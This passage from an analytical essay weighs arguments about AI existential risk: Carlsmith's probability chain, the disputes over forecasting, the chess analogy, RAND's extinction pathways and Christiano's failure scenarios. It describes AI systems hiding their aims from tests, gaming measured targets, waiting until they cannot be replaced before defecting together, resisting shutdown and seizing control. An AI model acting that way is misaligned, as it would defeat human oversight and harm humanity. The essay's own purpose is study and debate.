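She also objects to the chain as a whole. Large corporations pursue goals, control far more resources than any individual, seek power and don't fully share human values, so by the same reasoning they should have ended human control long ago. They cause serious problems, but people generally keep these within limits.

Corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go home, and a company can think only as well and as fast as its employees and their tools allow. Carlsmith likewise says that human abilities constrain corporations and human values guide them in ways that wouldn't apply to a corporation with no humans in it. This suggests that the comparison with corporations becomes less reassuring as companies replace more of their staff with AI.

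Carlsmith's 40 per cent figure for complete disempowerment is a judgement about this whole contest between human correction and AI resistance. He does not specify which weapons, institutions or machines the systems would use to win it, so this part of the chain is what Machamer and colleagues call a black box.

### Would losing control be a catastrophe?

The chain ends with people permanently losing power, which they might survive. Carlsmith gives no separate probability of extinction, so it is a mistake to quote his 5 or 10 per cent as the chance that everyone dies.

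His last premise, to which he assigns a probability of 95 per cent, is that permanent disempowerment would destroy most of humanity's future prospects. Thorstad mentions work by the philosopher Adam Bales that distinguishes several meanings of disempowerment, many of which could fall well short of existential catastrophe. For example, people might lose their influence over world affairs but continue to live well. Others suggest that AI systems might be wiser than people or have lives worth living themselves.

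Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI systems could eventually be right, especially if they are conscious. He objects to AI systems forcing that future on people who never chose it. This is a good reason to avoid losing control by accident, but it doesn't show that the result would be worse than the future that people would have made. That depends on what the systems wanted, which is uncertain throughout the chain.

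### How far the result moves

Carlsmith assigns a 40 per cent probability to each of two premises that are major points of disagreement. The first is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and the second is that failures grow into complete disempowerment. The table shows his total if only these two probabilities change.

| | 10% chance of complete disempowerment | 40% | 80% |
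|---|---|---|---|
| **10% chance that safe systems are much harder to build** | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| **40%** | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| **80%** | 2.6% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

The highest result is 64 times the lowest, with the other four figures unchanged. Carlsmith got a similarly wide range, from about 1 to 40 per cent, when he tried low and high values for all the premises. His own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

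The method could underestimate the probability of catastrophe. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a smaller product. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People also find it hard to fully imagine that all the earlier premises have come true before judging the next one. And catastrophe could happen without one of the premises, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith considered adding a percentage point or two for such cases.

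To check for bias, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. This is only a weak check, because he already knew his first answer. Soares thinks the argument should instead list what must go right for humanity to survive, since survival also requires many things, and he puts the risk above 77 per cent.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues in the other direction. Bates says the premises are so uncertain that the product of their probabilities could vary by orders of magnitude, and a few very high values pull up the ordinary average. Using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to high values, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent and thinks the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. Commenters on the paper dispute the choice of a geometric mean.

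The choice of average matters a lot. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 25 per cent. The geometric mean is 5 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 13 per cent. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use 13 per cent. A smaller number may better describe the typical possibility, but much of the danger comes from the possibilities where the risk is high.

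### Should governments use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers' past accidents. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animals and with the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

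Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters judged the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among the experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, although they had months to persuade one another.

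A good track record wouldn't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet detecting the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and about a trillion with another. The first method also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number.

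Errors of this size matter because they greatly change the expected number of deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths, while a 0.01 per cent chance amounts to 830,000. The first figure could seem to justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor say a democratic government owes the people its restrictions would burden an explanation based on more than a guess. They prefer policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

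Carlsmith agrees that his figures are unstable and says people shouldn't put much weight on them. He gives them because people can agree that there is a "significant risk" while disagreeing about how large it is. He also argues that people often bet on the future through their actions, even when they make no forecast. For example, a government that doesn't regulate AI companies is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept.

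A reader made a similar point below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that those who want to limit other people's freedom should bear the burden of proof. This is a reasonable political principle, but it works better for harms that governments can repair afterwards.

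Another reader pointed out that the probability of disaster depends on what people do to prevent it, and forecasters who give a single number rarely say what prevention they assumed. Proponents have not solved this problem. One can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of making them useful. Two people who say 5 per cent may therefore be assuming very different efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

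*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasts as a way to see who predicts AI progress accurately and as a supplement to scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of progress and economic effects, which events can prove wrong within a few years. Researchers can similarly check some of Carlsmith's premises without waiting for a catastrophe, by finding out whether companies deploy systems that plan, whether those systems learn unintended aims and whether they resist being switched off.

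## Must proponents say how a smarter system would win?

Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would defeat everyone who tries to correct them, but he didn't say how they would do it. The most common reply to critics who ask how is that nobody can say, and that the argument doesn't need an answer. We can predict that a far stronger chess player will beat a weak one without predicting the moves.

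### From Vinge to Stockfish

The reply grew out of a problem for novelists. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once tried to write about a human with artificially increased intelligence. His editor rejected the story, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, says that writers who tried to extrapolate technology were running into "an opaque wall across the future". An author can't work out what a much smarter character would do. Vinge thought that human extinction was one possible outcome, but his main point was that prediction fails beyond that wall.

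Yudkowsky thinks we can sometimes predict the outcome of a smarter agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, he imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and his best guess at the next move would be the same for both, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn, but can predict that they will get there.

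A thought experiment shows how you can predict who will win without being able to predict their moves. Suppose you write down how likely you think each of Kasparov's possible chess moves is, and a machine then picks moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect Kasparov to win and the machine to lose. If Kasparov makes a move you thought unlikely, he has probably seen something you missed, whereas the machine has probably blundered.

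Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They replace Kasparov with the chess program Stockfish 17 and extend the point to AI systems that act in the real world. They argue that the smarter such a system is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

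The book also contains a long story in which an AI system called Sable takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer it as a forecast. They explain in If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you pick this setup?* that every detail in a story about the future is another chance to be wrong, and that their case rests on the general arguments in the first part of the book. In If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose a slow and comprehensible version of events. They would have liked to tell a hundred stories, because an outcome is easy to predict when almost every path leads to it.

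Proponents are right that any detailed story is less likely than the outcome it ends in, since the same outcome could happen in other ways. But the outcome can't be more likely than all the ways it could happen put together. Critics dispute that almost every path leads to catastrophe, and a hundred stories by people looking for paths that do wouldn't settle the question.

### What a rating predicts

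In chess, one can put a number on this kind of prediction with the Elo formula:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

- E is the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.
- d is that player's lead in rating points.

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With an 800-point lead, the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula doesn't include moves, so it is possible to predict a winner without knowing how they will win.

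However, the prediction is only as accurate as the ratings, which come from past games. Nobody can calculate d for a newcomer who has never played a rated game. Humanity and a superintelligence have no past games either, so calling the superintelligence "far stronger" is a judgement rather than a measurement.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that one can also predict that about half of many coin tosses will be heads without predicting any single toss, although a coin has no intelligence. Predicting an outcome without the steps is therefore ordinary, but it always needs a basis, such as the known odds of a coin toss. In the example of the drive to the airport, Yudkowsky says he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

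Proponents usually say that nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. If so, the chess argument supports the claim that it would get what it wants, but doesn't show that this would be bad for people. To show that, proponents still need instrumental convergence, including every part of it that Thorstad and Grace dispute.

Chess also has fixed rules. A player who is losing to Stockfish isn't allowed to unplug it, but people in a real conflict with a superintelligence could try. The superintelligence wouldn't be bound by rules either, and might bribe the person guarding the plug. This makes the result harder to predict, and it isn't obvious which side benefits. Some games also leave little room for skill, such as noughts and crosses, where a careful child can always draw however clever the opponent.

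### An extra knight

Both players start a normal game of chess with the same pieces. Matches in which a computer starts without some of its pieces show how far resources can make up for a lack of skill.

In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, played four games against the program Komodo with small handicaps in his favour, such as an extra pawn. He drew three and lost one. In 2020 Komodo played the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights, and Smerdon won the match 5–1. Under the Elo formula, that is the expected score for a player rated about 280 points above his opponent. Komodo was rated hundreds of points above Smerdon, so the missing knight more than cancelled the difference in skill. A queen is worth about three knights, so a grandmaster with a queen's advantage and time to think should win almost every game.

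But how much an extra knight helps depends on the opponent. Ordinary chess programs assume that the other player will always find the best reply, so in a bad position they are poor at setting traps that a human might fall into. Developers later trained a version of another program, Leela, specifically to play without a knight. Nakamura played 16 fast games against it and won only one. Fast games favour the computer, but Nakamura is a much stronger player than Smerdon, for whom the same handicap had been decisive.

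*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses chess to argue that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". In a conflict with a superintelligence, people would start with the armies, factories, power stations and off switches. The result would depend on whether that advantage is more like an extra knight or an extra queen, and on how large the gap in skill is, but nobody has measured either.

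### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish what an AI system can do from its power to affect the world. They expect AI to be transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were, but not to escape human control. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will more or less inevitably become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine whether it does. A mediocre system that runs an electricity grid has much more power than a brilliant one without money, network access or permission to act.

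Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also argues that "intelligence is not the same as power". In his reading of the Sable story, every obstacle Sable overcomes is a place where people could make a takeover harder. Companies could guard their models better against theft, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could read everything a more capable one writes. Kraus also finds the people in the story implausibly passive, since Sable's developers do no real safety testing even though it can prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

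Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". This is an odd comparison, because cavalrymen in 1825 were about as intelligent as soldiers are now. They would lose because a modern army has weapons that took two centuries of science and industry to develop. A superintelligence would have to invent its equivalent of those weapons and then get someone or something to build them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could do much of the research in simulation and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this might greatly speed up the work but doubts that it would make the hardest inventions easy.

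Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring than it seems because people often hand power to machines. dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to weaken the obstacles to AI's spread. Nielsen points out that people have already trusted much simpler systems with a great deal. Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead.

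Proponents have a better argument than the chess analogy, which is that companies and governments will give AI systems power because they benefit from doing so. That is a claim about particular institutions, so proponents have to defend it with evidence about those institutions rather than the fact that Stockfish beats everyone at chess.

### Can anyone test the prediction?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to predictions that a smarter system would win when proponents don't say how. They have an interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and that critics say will help destroy the world. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence. They argue that proponents count an AI system's bad behavior as a sign of alien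 aims, but attribute good behavior to training that makes the system seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The kindness is consistent with the plot, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

Proponents can make a testable claim without saying how a superintelligence would win. Yudkowsky's prediction about Kasparov doesn't specify the moves, yet a single game could count against it. Likewise, if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods and people survived, the claim that everyone would die would be false. The theory is hard to test because nobody can run this experiment safely, and if the claim is true, nobody would survive to record the result. Barnett and colleagues accept that proponents can't be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they want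 predictions about weaker systems.

S.K. replies in the forum post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no existing model could take over or manage without people, so even a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. This explains well why the absence of attempted takeovers tells us little. But it also supports part of the complaint, because good behaviour by today's models can then hardly count against the theory.

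S.K. does cite an observed example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which developed a fixation on spirals that nobody had asked for and that few people share. Barnett and colleagues say that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares list, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, is recognisably human. A fixation on spirals is not, so it is some evidence that training produces strange preferences, though very little evidence that those preferences would be deadly.

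Yudkowsky and Soares invite anyone who finds the Sable story unconvincing to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories rely on AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. By implication, good evidence that AI is easy to align, or that it would stay weak, ought to change their minds. A reliable way to read a system's aims would be evidence for the first, and repeated tests in which weaker overseers contained much stronger systems would be evidence for the second.

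But Yudkowsky and Soares have also argued that results from weak systems won't carry over to stronger ones. Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. By this argument, most of the evidence anyone could gather in advance couldn't count against the theory.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the break would be so sharp. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe failures and correct them. Kraus doesn't see why the break would be sharp either. People can partly test this disagreement. If safety methods that work on one generation of models keep working on the next, a sudden failure becomes less likely, though not impossible.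 If the methods stop working as models improve, Yudkowsky and Soares's view becomes more credible.

Nielsen expects less from such tests. He and a sceptical acquaintance discussed the risk at length, but neither could prove what he instinctively believed. Nielsen writes that they will find out who is right when superintelligence arrives, and he hopes he is wrong. He thinks people disagree because they need different amounts of evidence to convince them. Early in the twentieth century, the scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions could warm the climate because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models came only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of toy models. Getting past that stage may be harder than it was for climate science, because a superintelligence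 could come up with plans that no scientist has thought of.

### Too dangerous to explain

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a different reason for the lack of detail. The most convincing argument that humanity could go extinct would be a concrete description of how to cause it. Instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would persuade more people than the remark that a superintelligence might invent one, but publishing them would create the danger. When an AI investor complained to Nielsen that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong, Nielsen sympathised, but he considers the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

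He adds two paradoxes. A strong enough argument would lead people to act, and so might prevent the disaster it described. Any route to disaster that people can describe in full doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so the discussion necessarily omits the routes that only a superintelligence could find.

Publishing details can be dangerous. Nielsen recounts in a later talk that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee he knew such an easy way to build a bomb that he preferred to keep it to himself. After McPhee published Taylor's remarks, at least two people worked out their own plausible designs.

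Scientists have warned of a danger without publishing instructions for causing it. In 2024 a group of them explained in the journal *Science* why mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, might evade the immune defences of many species. They gave enough detail for other experts to assess the argument, and several members of the group publicly abandoned their own work in the area. Proponents of AI risk could also show dangerous details privately to a few trusted critics, much as governments let cleared scientists review secret weapon designs.

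The paradox also justifies withholding only some of the details critics want. Publishing a recipe for a weapon may be dangerous, but explaining why an AI system would want to use one, or why its owners would fail to notice, is much less so. Nielsen says that the paradoxes would hold even if the worries were "total baloney". Proponents would offer few details whether or not the risk was real, so the lack of detail isn't evidence for or against it.

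Nielsen suggests a way to discuss whether a catastrophic plan exists without writing one. In his thought experiment, someone asks an all-knowing oracle for a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager destroy the world in a month for 10,000 dollars. Whether such a "recipe for ruin" exists depends on physics and present technology, and is a separate question from whether a superintelligence could find it. A sceptic therefore can't rule out such a recipe by saying that nobody will build a godlike machine.

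Nielsen's example is ice-nine, a form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches and would turn the oceans solid. He argues that if ice-nine has never formed naturally, this shows only that it is unlikely to form by chance, not that it is impossible. Chance would almost never produce even a moderately complicated arrangement of molecules, but someone might still design one. Nielsen suspects that recipes for ruin do exist, but many people he has asked can't imagine one. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't shift the burden of proof.

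### How would humanity survive?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, do try to shift it. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they think there are four main ways this could happen:

| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
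|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | Progress is fast, and a great deal of money and talent is going into it |
| Cultural plateau | People ban research into such systems | The whole world would have to agree, although everyone wants the benefits |
| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | People and AI systems may compete for resources, and people will try to control them |
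| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | No safety system is perfectly reliable |

They consider survival over a few thousand years, which makes oversight especially demanding. A safety system with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a thousand years.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that this approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising stories of destruction. They argue that survival stories are speculative too, and conclude that anyone ruling out a significant risk would have to be unreasonably confident in them.

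That depends on what counts as significant, because only one of the four stories has to come true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding when the others had failed, the chance that all four failed would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent. The result can therefore be fairly low without extreme confidence in any one story. But the stories share weaknesses. A system that hid its aims well enough to pass its developers' tests might also escape detection later. If alignment and oversight always failed together, the chance that all four failed would rise to 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent.

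Sceptics who claim that the risk is close to zero are also making a forecast that needs support, so it is fair to ask them for a survival story. It is less fair to ask this of someone who says only that the case for catastrophe is unproven. If Ng couldn't say how humanity would survive the hostile aliens he mentioned, that wouldn't make the aliens any more likely. AI differs from the aliens in that companies are openly trying to build the systems in question, which gives the first premise some support. The second premise still needs an argument, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expressly leave aside exactly how AI systems would destroy humanity. Someone who thinks destruction is nearly certain has to show that all four stories fail, and can't show that oversight fails without saying something about how the systems would beat the people watching them.

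## By what steps could AI kill or disempower humanity?

In May 2025 three RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published a study of the steps that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne left aside. They set out to refute the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat".

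Vermeer, who came to the subject as a sceptic, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team counted only the death of every human as extinction, not a collapse of civilisation with survivors. They studied whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, so their findings can't be turned into a probability of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) uses a similarly strict standard. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave the survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it.

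### RAND's three cases

The nine nuclear-armed states have more than 12,000 warheads. AI wouldn't make these weapons more powerful, but it might make a nuclear war more likely. Vermeer and colleagues considered three ways it might start one: a government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might mislead leaders with propaganda or falsified data, or it might break into the control systems. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Like Willis and colleagues, they thought that even the whole stockpile would produce too little fallout and soot to kill everyone.

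Vermeer and colleagues were more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 3,000, it would have to kill all but one person in about 2.8 million. The team judged that engineered pathogens probably could approach 100 per cent lethality. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of the outbreak, and the AI would then have to infect them or kill them some other way. The team couldn't rule out extinction by this route, but didn't know whether it was likely.

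The third case was deliberate damage to the climate. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could leave no habitable place on Earth. Ordinary global warming, even if it sped up, would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. He and his colleagues call the release of these gases a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis. But a government could release them without AI, and the researchers admit that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

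An operation on that scale would be hard to keep secret. In 2018 scientists reported, from air samples, that someone was breaking the worldwide ban on an ozone-destroying gas. The extra emissions were only about 13,000 tonnes a year, and the climate scenario needs more than 10,000 times that amount in total. Air samples can detect a gas only after it has escaped, but an industry that large would also need factories, raw materials and many workers, which could be noticed earlier.

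An attacker could combine methods, so each would need to do less damage. Survivors of one catastrophe would also be more vulnerable to the next natural one. RAND's argument that humanity would survive is therefore strongest for a single catastrophe followed by a recovery.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
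- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

They think an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Without the fourth, an AI would probably shut down before it reached the last survivors of a pandemic, because power stations and data centres would stop working once most people had died. Vermeer still finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone one day.

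The study answers Cristianini's request for a tangible scenario better than most proponents have. It also turns a vague worry into specific abilities that people can watch for. But it covers only three methods, and its claim that extinction requires an AI with that objective applies only to them. A system that took over all the farmland for some other purpose would kill people without aiming to. People would resist long before then, so this would happen only if the system had already become too powerful to stop.

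### Control first, killing later

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply by the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, centres on the argument that an AI could first gain control of humanity and cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They gain control by showing enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

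The example makes conquest look easier than it was. German troops had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days when the bombs fell, so the Dutch were surrendering to an army already in their country. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. The occupiers also relied on Dutch officials and workers, and Allied armies drove them out within five years. After a worldwide takeover, though, there would be no allies abroad to do the same.

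A reader objected in the comments that the Observatory had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only techniques for causing extinction. The reader also asked for an example of a strategy an AI might use. The reply was that someone who controls a population can order part of it to kill the rest, as has happened in many genocides, and that an AI would be in no hurry.

The Observatory is right that the order of events matters. An AI that already had control wouldn't need to hide. It could use human workers until it had machines to replace them, and it might decide only much later that it had no use for people. RAND's figures on lethality are of little use in assessing a sequence like that. But most of the difficulty then lies in gaining control, where Carlsmith's chain has a gap and the Observatory offers only a list of possibilities, such as manipulating social media,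 hacking banks and hiring people with the money. The Observatory concedes that all this is speculative and that calculations would do little to settle it.

### Does AI need people?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that AI has good reason to keep people alive. It says that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the environment, and that greater intelligence does not decide the outcome. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

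Richards and colleagues say none of the three causes applies to current AI. AI can't hunt people unless someone gives it weapons, and its effect on the climate depends on how people power it. We supply its resources, including electricity, chips and cables, so it doesn't compete with us for them. A superintelligence would presumably understand that it depends on us and protect humanity, much as we have reason to protect the plants that produce our oxygen.

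*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) supports part of the biological argument. Small bodies, varied diets and the ability to shelter helped animals survive the asteroid impact, and palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that mattered. Across mass extinctions, the most widespread groups usually did best, which fits RAND's point about how scattered people are. But surviving an asteroid is very different from surviving a rival that makes plans. Klotz also concludes that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it. He expects even a well-aligned AGI to inherit this problem, although he is generalising from only one species.

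The Devonian plants also weaken the reassurance, because they changed the world enough to kill most of what lived in it without great intelligence or any wish to harm. Their example counts equally against the idea that superior minds naturally exterminate inferior ones and the idea that only a hostile mind could cause an extinction.

AI's dependence on human labour is a stronger argument, but it would protect people less than Richards and colleagues suggest. A system that needed human labour would have a reason to keep enough workers alive, but not to leave them in charge, just as farmers depend on their cattle but still control them. The system would also have a reason to end its dependence, since the people who maintain its power supply could shut it down. Dependence therefore makes early extermination unlikely but doesn't rule out an early loss of control.

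It also works only on a system that has a goal of continuing to run. An AI without that goal, or one following the orders of a person who wanted everyone dead, might destroy the infrastructure it ran on. By RAND's reasoning, it would then probably fail to reach the last survivors, but it could kill an enormous number of people first.

### Would there be time to step in?

Richards and colleagues expect people to have many chances to intervene, which they call checkpoints. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this into a formal argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to make, or fail to make, several decisions:

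- whether to build it;
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs;
- whether to automate the whole economy;
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- whether to shut it down once it became threatening.

Each decision is an opportunity to step in, so people can prevent the catastrophe. Pinker makes the case more briefly, advising anyone who can imagine an all-powerful doomsday computer not to build one. But even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that people could prevent the catastrophe, not that they would.

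Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are weak, because a superintelligence would already exist. It could make money on the financial markets, hack into military networks, use false identities to win people over and keep copies of itself in many places. It might become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. In 2016, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

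This reply depends largely on the definition of superintelligence. A system that is better than people at everything will be better at hacking and persuasion, but that doesn't settle whether it would win, for the same reasons that the chess analogy doesn't. It also can't mine copper or repair a transformer by hacking. It could use stolen money to pay people to do those jobs, but it would still depend on people, as Richards and colleagues say.

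Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint, but they see two problems. First, developers might not recognise a dangerous system in time, because new models have shown abilities that nobody predicted and the tools for inspecting them can give plausible but misleading explanations. Second, everyone would have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

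### How much runs without people?

Automation of the economy should be the easiest checkpoint to see. Richards and colleagues say that mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres, internet cables and all the logistics that connect them would have to run by themselves.

As of late 2026, machines do parts of this work with few people on site. Driverless lorries haul iron ore in Western Australia, and automated cranes and vehicles move containers in the port of Rotterdam. But these are separate systems, each with its own engineers and repair crews, and nobody has joined them into a chain that could maintain and extend itself. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024.

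Axios reported in September that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control of them. To do that, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

An AI that killed everyone now would therefore soon lose its electricity. It is harder to say how long this will remain true. Richards and colleagues expected robotics to lag far behind software, because machines take longer than programs to copy and improve. Robots might improve faster if AI took over much of the engineering research, but companies would still need years to build the necessary mines and factories.

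Automation is also hard to use as a warning because each step, such as automating a port, a warehouse or a tax office, is a sensible investment and looks like ordinary economic progress. Nobody has a strong reason to stop at any particular step. Several proponents think the catastrophe itself could happen through a series of such steps.

### Failure without an attack

In *What failure looks like* (2019), written long before his September warning about loss of control, Christiano described two ways it could happen. He thinks disaster will probably not come from a malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

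In his slower version, the trouble starts because AI is best at pursuing goals that people can measure. Reported crimes are easier to count than actual crimes, and how satisfied people say they are is easier to measure than how well their lives are going. Training a system to improve the measured figure works well at first, because the figure and the real goal mostly improve together. As the system gets better, it finds ways to improve the figure without advancing the goal, for example by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. People hand more and more decisions to such systems and understand less and less of what is going on. Reformers who try to correct the targets face systems that are extremely good at producing reassuring numbers.

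In the faster version in *What failure looks like*, the systems do have aims of their own. Training might favour systems that try to gain influence, because influence helps them score well. They would behave well as long as people could replace them. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a major cyberattack, many of them might stop cooperating at about the same time, and people who had come to rely on them would be unable to recover.

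Christiano also explained why nobody would use the off switch. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined that people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the system as a whole could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that didn't want to go back.

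Bad targets are an old problem, which makes Christiano's slower scenario easier to believe but also suggests an objection. Schools have taught to the test and police forces have manipulated their crime figures, and journalists, inspectors and voters have often found out. For the scenario to end in permanent loss of control, this kind of correction has to fail almost everywhere. That might happen if the journalists and inspectors relied on the same kind of AI, but it is less likely if people keep some ways of checking results without AI.

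### Small harms that add up

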